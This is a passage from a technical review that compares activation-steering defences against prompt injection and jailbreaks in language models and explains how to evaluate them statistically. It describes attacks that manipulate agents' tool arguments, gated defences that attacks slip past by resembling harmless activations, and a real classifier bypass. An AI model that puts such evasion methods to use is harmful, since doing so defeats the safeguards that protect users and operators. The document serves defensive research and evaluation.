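CounterSteer more than halved the attacker's success rate per attempt, but that helps only a little when the attacker can keep trying. SecAlign did much better, although its training data included the same families of attack. The attacker succeeded on only one sample against CounterSteer, and three against the undefended model, under a stricter count that required the attacker's exact text to reach the tool. The looser count is more relevant to a user whose email goes to the wrong person.

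Earlier tests with a fixed set of attacks had found much lower success rates. When the injected text was in a web page, argument manipulation succeeded 13.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 17.3% on Qwen3-30B. The samples differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a single attempt per case can understate the risk.

The edit may be acting in the wrong place. Probes on activations from the injected text could barely predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's argument (AUROC 0.53), while probes on activations from the point where the model wrote the argument reached 0.82 to 0.90. Russinovich also tried steering at that point, using the highest dose that left the model working properly, but the attacker still succeeded on 11 of 18 samples. A gate in front of the same edit wouldn't solve this. He recommends adding software that tracks where each argument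 came from.

Performance also varied between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, no usable dose stopped argument manipulation. On GLM-4.5-Air, multi-turn attacks that aimed to make the agent call the wrong tool still succeeded 78.1% of the time, down from 94.8%.

### Why a fixed dose still sets a sensitivity

CounterSteer has no threshold for acting, but its dose limits how strong a signal it can cancel, so an injection with a stronger signal can still succeed. In the earlier example, a dose of 4 removed the signal from the activation at (3,4) but left 3.7 units in the one at (3,6). An injection can also succeed if it depends on a different signal. There is evidence that some do, since CounterSteer reduced the success of some kinds of injection by 65% to 79% but of another kind by only 34%.

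Raising the dose cancels more of the signal but also loses more useful work. The table shows this trade-off for gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo, without the correction for special characters.

| Dose α | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 8.06, the dose chosen | 8.5% | 82.0% |

The tradeoff was sharper for Qwen3-30B, where raising α from 12 to 14 lowered attack success from 9.4% to 3.3% but increased the loss on harmless tasks from about 5 percentage points to 20.

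Cutting the dose by a fifth raised attack success from 9.6% to 59.6% on one set of argument attacks against gpt-oss-20b. An attacker could achieve a similar reduction by making the activations 25% longer, because the same subtraction turns a longer activation through a smaller angle. Russinovich tried 14 kinds of text and could lengthen the relevant activations by at most 0.6%, so evasion by this route is unlikely on gpt-oss-20b. He didn't test text optimised to have little of the signal that CounterSteer removes.

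### Where text came from and what it says

CounterSteer edits only tool results, a condition the attacker doesn't control. As long as the software labels tool results correctly, the edit applies to everything the attacker can write in them, so m is zero. A gate that reads the text, however, bases its decision on text the attacker chooses.

CounterSteer protects the model only where the labels on the text reflect the risk. If a user copies text from a malicious page into a message, the software labels it as the user's own. CounterSteer also doesn't edit text the model generates, including any part of a tool result that the model repeats in its reasoning. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a document, even a correct label doesn't determine whether the agent should follow them.

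Source labels don't help decide which of a user's requests to refuse, because harmful and harmless requests come from the same source. Editing all user text would cause the same over-refusal as fixed refusal vectors. CounterSteer can weaken instructions in every tool result with moderate side effects because most tool results are meant to supply information, whereas a user's message is supposed to contain instructions. Its results therefore support fixed edits against prompt injection much more than fixed edits that add refusal.

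### Attacks that resemble harmless input

Some conditional defences compare an activation with a reference for harmless text and leave it alone if the two are similar. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that such defences are blind to attacks that resemble the reference. Let R be the reference, which might be a range of directions typical of harmless prompts, and let τ be a threshold. The defence acts at one layer only if

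similarity(h, R) < τ.

An attack that produces a similarity of τ or more avoids the edit. Checking every token doesn't help if the similarity stays that high throughout the answer.

So far, this argument only restates that the gate doesn't act on inputs it classifies as harmless. It becomes a claim about security only with the further premise that an attack can bring its activation inside the reference and still obtain a harmful answer. Mitra's proof sketch took that premise from experiments. In November 2026, he added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, and that the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. The conditional statement doesn't depend on them, but the claim that real attacks can exploit the gap still needs evidence.

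If an attack produced the same activations as a harmless prompt at every token of a layer, the later layers would compute the same result and the model would begin its answer the same way. A successful attack must therefore produce different activations from that prompt at one or more tokens. A gate can miss the difference because it uses less information than the later layers do, often a single similarity score from one token. The gate's reference for harmless activations may also be too broad and include activations that no harmless prompt would produce.

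AlphaSteer does not edit an activation that lies entirely in its harmless directions. This protects harmless requests, but it also leaves the model unprotected against any attack confined to those directions, however strong the steering.

The argument fits CAST less well because its condition vector comes from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and isn't simply a reference for harmless text. An attack can still fall on the wrong side of CAST's threshold, which would be an ordinary missed detection.

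Two other experiments make it plausible that an attacker could stay within AlphaSteer's harmless directions. The attack on Falcon-Mamba's detector produced harmful answers without triggering it, and multi-turn attacks on circuit breakers led to harmful answers whose activations a classifier labeled harmless. Neither experiment measured how easy this would be against AlphaSteer.

Mitra proposes checking the model's activations again after it has begun to answer. But a probe on the answer also classifies some activations as harmless, so the same argument applies. Experiments are needed to determine whether attackers find it harder to disguise an answer than a prompt.

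## How predictable each approach is

An operator may want to predict which runtime edit a request will receive, how the model will then behave, and whether both predictions will still hold for a new topic or model version, or after other edits are added. With a fixed addition, the operator can predict only the edit. Every request receives the same vector at the same strength, but the effect can vary from request to request.

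### Which edit a request receives

With a fixed addition, the operator knows the change, αv, before the request arrives. With a gate, the change is either αv or nothing. While the gate stays closed, the model computes exactly what the original would, so earlier tests of the original model still apply to those requests. Even a small fixed edit changes the computation on every request, so those tests are not guaranteed to apply.

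The drawback is the jump at the threshold, where a trivial rewording can turn an answer into a refusal.

The operator can log every score and every time the gate fires, so an investigator can later check whether the edit acted on a disputed answer. A log of only the firings would omit attacks that the gate missed, so the operator also needs scores for at least a sample of the requests that didn't trigger it.

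A graded edit has no jump. For AlphaSteer, whose push is λΔh, two activations h₁ and h₂ receive pushes that differ by at most

λ‖Δ‖·|h₁ − h₂|,

where ‖Δ‖ is the most that Δ can stretch a vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Δ doubled the second number and erased the first, so ‖Δ‖ is 2. At λ = 1, activations 0.01 apart receive pushes at most 0.02 apart. But nearly every request gets a different edit, so a reviewer has no short list of cases to check. The log also has to hold more detail. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* multiplies two factors, one that shrinks when the activation already matches the desired behaviour and one that shrinks when the prompt is unfamiliar. A small edit could mean either, unless the operator logs both.

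Rerouting has no adjustable threshold and no separate edit to log. To find out how it changed the model's processing of a particular request, the operator would have to run the original model on the same text and compare activations.

A prepared refusal is the most predictable response to a flagged request because the operator knows its exact text in advance, which is not possible with any activation edit.

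### Several gates at once

With k independent gates, each controlling its own edit, a request can receive any one of up to 2^k combinations of edits. Three gates allow 8 combinations and ten allow 1,024. The number is smaller if some conditions exclude each other. A rule that applies a single edit when any of its conditions is met has only two outcomes.

Most combinations of gates are rare, which makes them hard to test. Suppose ten gates each fire independently on 1% of requests. Out of a million requests, about 4,300 would trigger two or more gates, but only about 92 would trigger a particular pair and no other gate. A test on 1,000 ordinary requests would usually contain no example of that pair.

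Gates can also affect one another. An edit at layer 10 changes the activation that a gate at layer 20 scores, so it may open or close the later gate. Scoring the whole prompt before applying any edit avoids this, but two moderate edits in similar directions can still add up to a change large enough to garble the text.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the separate switches with one graded edit. For each kind of harm, they train a small network b_k(h) that should be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. They then merge the networks into

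B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln Σ exp(−κ·b_k(h)),

which for large κ is close to the smallest b_k. Whenever B is negative, the method makes the smallest change to the activation's course that satisfies a condition for raising B. On Qwen2 1.5B, the share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with one of 14 networks, and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. This is encouraging evidence that safety edits can combine well, although the harmful-answer rate doesn't reveal the combination's effect on harmless requests.

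### The same edit on different inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering separately for each input. They tested two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. For each question, they applied the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how much the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour. They used the slope of a line fitted to these points as the measure of the vector's effect on that question.

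In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, so a higher dose pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. An average can hide this, since slopes of 2 and −1 average 0.5, which looks like a modest success. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

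Later work explains part of the difference between behaviours. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 datasets. Their best predictor compares the squared length of the mean difference μ with the spread within each set:

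signal-to-noise ratio = |μ|²/(total variance of positive set + total variance of negative set)

In the running example, the harmful and harmless averages are 1 apart. If each set has a total variance of 0.25, the ratio is 2. If each has a variance of 2, the ratio is 0.25. Across the six models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models for a different measure, how easily a linear readout can recover the concept. Developers can use such measures to spot an unreliable vector, but the measures predict average effects and can't identify the requests on which a good vector will fail.

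*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended answers instead of multiple-choice questions. It used 1.4 million answers from three small models, which were steered towards 150 concepts ranging from using emojis to adopting a persona. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, and for some concepts the steering went from too weak to too strong within a narrow range. Only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates average over every strength tested, including many that were clearly too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better.

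Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at the first few tokens of the answer. It reached an F1 score of about 0.7 on new concepts. The effect of a fixed edit on an individual request is therefore partly predictable, but only once the model has begun to answer.

### Side effects on refusal

A vector built for an unrelated purpose can change how often a model refuses. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0,1) and a vector for some other trait is v = (2,−0.5). Adding v at a dose of 2 moves the average for harmful prompts from (3,2) to (7,1), so its refusal component falls from 2 to 1, the level of harmless prompts.

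In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, both plain and combined with two simple attacks that needed only text access. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the change was typically below 15 points.

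They then fitted a line for each model and attack:

change in attack success per unit of dose = γ₀ + γ₁·cos(v, r)

For one of the attacks, the line explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, γ₁ was −125, so a vector with a cosine 0.1 higher reduced attack success by about 12.5 points more per unit of dose. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the line explained only 2%. The statistics published for that model imply about nine vectors, so the fits, though mostly strong, rest on little data.

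A vector's alignment with the refusal direction also appeared to affect responses to harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector that opposed this direction reduced false refusals, while one aligned with it made them much more common.

Subtracting the overlap with r from v reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. It would have removed the change entirely if the overlap were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed component.

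Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the direction that causes the damage instead of assuming it is r. They then subtract v's component along that direction, as Surgical does, to get a cleaned vector. They call their method CAST, but it has no gate and is unrelated to conditional activation steering.

Training minimises a safety loss, which rises when steering makes refusal words less likely on harmful prompts. Two limits apply. The cleaned vector's output must stay within a distance ε of the original vector's on prompts that elicit the trait, and refusal words must not become more likely on harmless prompts. The full objective is

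L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂·L_false refusal.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ grow while training exceeds the corresponding limit and shrink otherwise.

Li and Kasneci tested three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) in seven scenarios: plain requests, three attacks used in training, and three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives average attack success and then the worst case.

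| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect on Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. False refusals rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model on XSTest, and hardly at all on everyday instructions. For corrigibility on Llama, removing both limits raised false refusals by 50 points.

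This is good evidence that developers can remove much of a vector's damage to safety. But the main tests cover only the three most steerable traits, and the optimisation isn't guaranteed to find the best direction or meet the limits exactly. Li and Kasneci also fit the direction to one vector in one model, so a new model version would probably need another fit.

### After a change of domain or model

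An edit can pass tests on plain harmful requests and still weaken a model against attacks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models, with training examples or constraints meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of these methods, the partial subtraction that Surgical uses, lowered the share of safe responses from 97% to 94% for plain harmful requests and from 55% to 30% under jailbreaks. Safety under jailbreaks fell for every method in every model, by 5 to 30 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations of jailbroken harmful requests lay close to those of harmless requests, which may explain why an edit that encourages answers to harmless requests also affected jailbroken harmful ones.

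Thresholds have the same problem, as CAST's misfires on mathematics showed. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how large the error can be in a task unrelated to harm. A model's answer stood only if its stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on ARC science questions to keep the error rate below 20%, then applied it to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In five models, the error rate exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

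A dose or method that works on one model may not work on another. Fan and colleagues needed doses more than 20 times smaller on Llama 3.2 3B than on the other two models when using vectors taken from a trained probe. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models didn't improve, and some got worse. Those methods target factual accuracy and task performance, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusal vectors.

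### What a bound on the edit limits

The size of a fixed addition is known exactly:

|h' − h| = α|v|

If the later layers can amplify a change in the activations by at most a factor of K, adding αv changes the next-token scores by at most Kα|v|. This bound can be too loose to be useful. If each of 20 remaining layers could double a change, K would be about a million, and the bound would allow almost any output.

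*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives a more detailed limit on the divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering:

KL ≤ α²a²/4 + Laα³/4 + L²α⁴/16

Here a is the first-order change in the scores per unit of dose, and L limits how sharply the response curves. Even a small limit weakens quickly over a long answer. If the divergence is at most ε at every token, it is at most Tε over T tokens, and a standard inequality then limits the change in the probability of any outcome, including a harmful answer, to

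√(Tε/2).

With ε = 0.01, the bound allows a change of up to 32 percentage points after 20 tokens. After 200 tokens it allows up to 100 points, so it rules out no change at all.

When a model always picks the highest-scoring token, a tiny change can alter the text completely. If "I" scores 5.00 and "Sure" scores 4.99, a shift of 0.02 between them can turn a refusal into an answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) raises this point about limits on weight changes and adds that keeping a model close to the original prevents it from becoming either much less safe or much safer.

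### Formal guarantees and their assumptions

Some researchers borrow guarantees from control theory, where engineers prove that a machine will stay within a safe region. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, define a margin m as a toxicity threshold minus the current toxicity score. Their filter adjusts the first token's activation so that, at every later time t,

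m(t) ≥ min(m(0), m_c),

where m_c is a target margin. The proof treats the model's layers as continuous time. It excludes separate layers, finite numerical precision, random sampling of tokens and any limit on the size of the edit. It also requires a smooth toxicity classifier and a prompt that starts with enough margin. The demonstration used a model with two tokens and one attention head. Even there, 1.3% of 150 trials broke the required margin, though none crossed the toxicity threshold. Singh and colleagues suspect that the cause was updating the edit in steps instead of continuously.

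Tran and colleagues apply related mathematics to real language models. Their theorem concerns activations and holds only locally, and only if the trained networks have learned what is harmful. It doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee for text. In their tests, nine attacks also used to build the training data had an average success rate of at most 1.3% on each of four models. But an adaptive attack kept out of training had a success rate of 53% on Gemma 2 9B, varying by about 23 points across five training runs.

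Statistical guarantees make fewer assumptions about how the model works. A developer tests the complete system on sample requests and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. For example, if none of 300 randomly chosen requests produces a harmful answer, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. *C-SafeGen* (2026) derives such limits for a system with a guardrail, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses a related method to control how often steering intervenes. The related method assumes that calibration and deployment requests are exchangeable, meaning that they don't differ systematically. This assumption can fail when the system receives requests from a new domain, and attackers deliberately violate it.

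Choosing a dose this way needs extra care because the standard method, conformal risk control, assumes that the loss never rises as the developer increases a setting. That assumption may not hold for steering, since Fan and colleagues found that steering success rises and then falls with dose. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) notes that the method can fail arbitrarily badly without this assumption, and proves alternative guarantees for procedures whose results are stable when the calibration data change slightly.

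*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, so it does not need representative requests. The bound does not apply to other prompts, and an attacker can choose which prompt to send.

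## Which tests should decide between them

Formal guarantees cover too little to settle the choice, so a deployer has to rely on tests. PatchBench comes closest to a fair test. Canesse and colleagues tuned each method on separate data and tested it on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. But they ran each method at only one setting, used attacks that did not adapt, and did not test a fixed refusal behind CAST's gate. A test that could change a deployer's choice would fill those gaps.

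### Matching the setting, the attacker and the data

Comparing methods at a single setting often doesn't show which is better. In one of Russinovich's comparisons on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against AGRI and 9.1% against CounterSteer, but AGRI also lost more than twice as much harmless work. A matched test would raise CounterSteer's dose until attack success also fell to 6.2%, then compare the harmless tasks. Testers can also set every method to refuse the same share of harmless prompts and compare attack success. Rerouting has no dose, so the developer would have to train several versions with different loss weights.

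A fair comparison also needs to give attackers the same access and number of attempts against each method, and to count successes by the same rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack sampled 392 answers per request and kept the best, while the older one got a single answer, so the extra attempts alone could explain much of the gap.

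Even a shared judge can favour one method. If the judge recognises a share t of harmful answers and wrongly counts a share f of the others as harmful, a true attack success rate of a appears as

t·a + f(1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because t and f are 0.9 and 0.3 for one system and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other. Steering could easily cause this problem, since strong edits can garble text and some judges count garbled text as compliance. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each method separately.

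Tuning and testing on the same data also gives misleading results. Russinovich fixed the doses, data splits and hypotheses before running each final test once. One alternative configuration beat the deployed one in every comparison on development data, but the result reversed on the test data. Development and test data can still overlap after they are split. In one set of 52 test samples, 12 used a template that differed from a development template only in letter case or a single space. Those 12 did not change the result, but holding out whole attack families is safer than holding out individual prompts.

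### Controls

Four controls rule out the main alternative explanations for a good result.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No defence | The attacks would have failed anyway |
| The same edit, always on | The edit is harmless enough to need no gate |
| A fixed refusal behind the same detector | The detector provides all the benefit |
| A random direction of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would work |

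The fixed refusal matters most for gated edits. In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, it stopped as many attacks as the edit did.

A comparison with random directions needs many draws to be convincing. In one of Russinovich's tests, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random one of matching size. He drew only seven random directions. A direction with no special effect would have a one in eight chance of beating all seven, so the p-value was 0.125. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 draws.

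Running the undefended model more than once is also worthwhile. On the same AgentDojo cases, attack success against Russinovich's undefended model ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%, even though the model always picked the most likely token. A tester who ran the defended and undefended models only once each could mistake some of this variation for an effect of the edit.

### What zero successes show

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed occasionally in use. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives an upper limit. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% limit is

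z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96.

One of Russinovich's tests had no successes in 52 trials, so the upper limit on the success rate is 3.84/55.84, or 6.9%. His replay of human-written attacks had none in 2,052, so its limit is 0.19%.

The second figure looks better than it is, because only 128 of the 2,052 attacks worked on the undefended model. Zero successes among those 128 gives an upper limit of 2.9%, which is more informative about the defence.

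Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 tests without a failure, about ten times as many as ruling out 1%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass every one 59% of the time.

A tester comparing two methods needs about 3,700 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Running both methods on the same prompts can reduce this number if the methods tend to fail on the same ones. In one test of 180 cases, 12 attacks succeeded against CounterSteer and 9 against SecAlign, but a difference that small in a test of this size could easily be due to chance.

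### Why repeated attempts are not independent trials

These formulas assume independent trials. Russinovich's attacker tried to manipulate tool arguments 24 times on each of 18 samples, and 30.3% of the attempts succeeded. All 24 attempts failed on five of the samples. If every attempt had been independent with the same chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on every sample.

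Attempts on the same sample tend to succeed or fail together, so 432 attempts contain less information than 432 independent trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per sample and ρ is the correlation between them. Even if ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.3, so the 432 attempts provide as much information as about 131 independent ones.

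An adaptive attacker also chooses each attempt based on the result of the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. If ten campaigns of 1,000 messages all fail, the sample size is 10, not 10,000, and the upper limit on a similar campaign's chance of success is 28%.

A failed campaign is informative only if the attacker would probably have beaten a weak defence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. One failure multiplies the odds that the defence is strong by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of strong defences, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the attacker's success against a model known to be vulnerable, and the undefended control can serve as that model.

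Another option is to measure how much an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, it found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. These comparisons cover whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of a runtime edit. Testers could isolate it by using the same method to compare versions of one model.

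### How many harmless requests a test needs

Most benchmarks are too small to measure a low false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a test with 500 harmless requests has a 61% chance of recording no false positives.

The table shows the expected number of false positives at a true rate of 0.1%, and the 95% Wilson interval if the test records that number.

| Harmless requests | False positives | 95% interval |
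|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Testing 10,000 requests gives the rate only to within a factor of about two. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate would require about 47,000 requests per detector.

The test requests should also resemble the service's own traffic. A test on a hundred thousand everyday instructions would give a precise figure for those instructions but little information about how an intervention performs on a hospital's questions.

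### An expected-cost comparison

With measured error rates, a deployer can compare the methods by expected cost. Let M and B be the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If a method lets the model answer a share a of the harmful requests and spoils a share q of the harmless ones, its cost is

M·a·H + B·q·C + R,

where H is the harm from each harmful answer, C is the cost of each spoiled request and R is the running cost.

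The following example uses invented values for a million requests:

- The undefended model answers 50% of harmful requests.
- An always-on edit lowers this to 2% but spoils 5% of harmless requests. Its running cost is negligible.
- A detector costs $500 to run, catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.
- Refusing every flagged request leaves 5% of harmful requests answered.
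- Applying the edit to flagged requests leaves 6.8% answered (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%) but spoils only half of the harmless requests flagged by mistake.
- Each spoiled request costs $1.

| Harmful requests per million | Harm per answer | No defence | Gated edit | Gated refusal | Fixed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | $500 | $1,068 | $1,550 | $50,015 |
| 100 | $100 | $5,000 | $1,680 | $2,000 | $50,195 |
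| 100 | $10,000 | $500,000 | $69,000 | $51,500 | $69,995 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $50.0m | $6.80m | $5.00m | $2.05m |
| 10,000 | $10 | $50,000 | $7,795 | $6,490 | $51,500 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $50.0m | $6.80m | $5.00m | $2.05m |

At 100 harmful requests per million, each increase in severity changes the cheapest option, from no defence to the gated edit, then the gated refusal, then the fixed edit. The cheapest option also changes with the share of harmful traffic. When each harmful answer costs $10, no defence is cheapest at 100 harmful requests per million and the gated refusal at 10,000.

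The fixed edit costs less at high severity partly because the example keeps the detector's threshold constant. A deployer worried about a million-dollar harm would make the detector more sensitive. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. At 100 harmful requests per million, refusing flagged requests would cost about $520,000, roughly a quarter of the fixed edit's cost.

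That advantage depends on the detector's catch rate staying high under attack. If adaptive attackers reduced it from 99% to below about 96%, the fixed edit would again be the better choice, provided it still limited harmful answers to 2%. For severe harms, the most useful number is therefore each method's failure rate against an attacker who has adapted to it.

Anthropic's choices are consistent with this reasoning. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, which has stronger skills in that field, knowing that the margin would block some harmless work.

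The harm per answer, H, is the hardest value to estimate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. These scores would help rank jailbreaks but don't provide a dollar value. A deployer should check whether the preferred method stays the same when H is ten times higher or lower.

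### Official guidance and deployment decisions

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using third parties to produce or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

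The process applies to any safeguard, so it doesn't favour fixed or conditional edits. Its first step helps by stating a limit on attack success, because the methods can be matched at that limit before their drawbacks are compared.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could use such evidence to decide whether to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, red-teamers try to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each person gets answered over time. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as account bans, then combines the results with a model of how long novices would persist to estimate the added risk. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold,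 the developer doesn't release the system.

These curves show differences between defences that a single attack success rate does not. Suppose red-teamers succeed on 10 of 20 requests against each of two defences. Each success against the first takes another ten hours of work, while a single ten-hour search against the second finds a method that works for all ten. The attack success rate is 50% in both cases, but the second defence is much weaker.

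Clymer and colleagues also require testing to continue after release and to give enough warning to fix a weakness before the risk crosses the threshold. Their safety case is hypothetical, and its risk estimate depends on expert judgements about how attackers behave.

Some companies and regulators already link evidence about safeguards to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for a report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. An internal advisory group uses the report to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a 2025 EU framework requires companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment.

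Fable 5 shows why reassessment matters. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before launch and that no one found a universal jailbreak. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower bypass, and it imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and access resumed on 1 July. The 99% figure is weak evidence about other bypasses because the new classifier was trained to block the reported technique.

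### Evidence only the deployer can gather

Outside researchers can run attacks and benchmarks, but they can't see how often a safeguard intervenes in real traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the older model. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the hidden edits it first planned for some AI-development requests would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Neither figure gives a false-positive rate, since some of the interventions would have been correct.

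A deployer should report the flag rate per session as well as per request, because one interruption can spoil a long task. If a detector flags 0.1% of requests independently, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests will contain at least one flag.

A deployer can estimate false positives with little effort by running the detector without acting on its flags and having people review a sample of them. If the detector flags 500 of a million requests and reviewers find that 80 of 100 sampled flags are wrong, about 0.04% of requests are false positives. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a new classifier had reduced biology-related switches by about 85% across its products. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it missed.

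Missed harmful requests are hard to find in ordinary traffic. If a detector misses ten harmful requests in every million requests, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random unflagged ones will probably find none. The reviewer would find more by reading requests that scored just below the threshold, but would still miss those that an attacker had disguised well. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the miss rate mainly by red-teaming.

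A fixed edit produces no flags to review, so to measure its effect on harmless work, the deployer would have to randomly assign conversations to the edited or original model and compare how often users complete their tasks. Detecting a drop in task completion from 80% to 79% with 80% probability would take about 25,600 conversations in each group.
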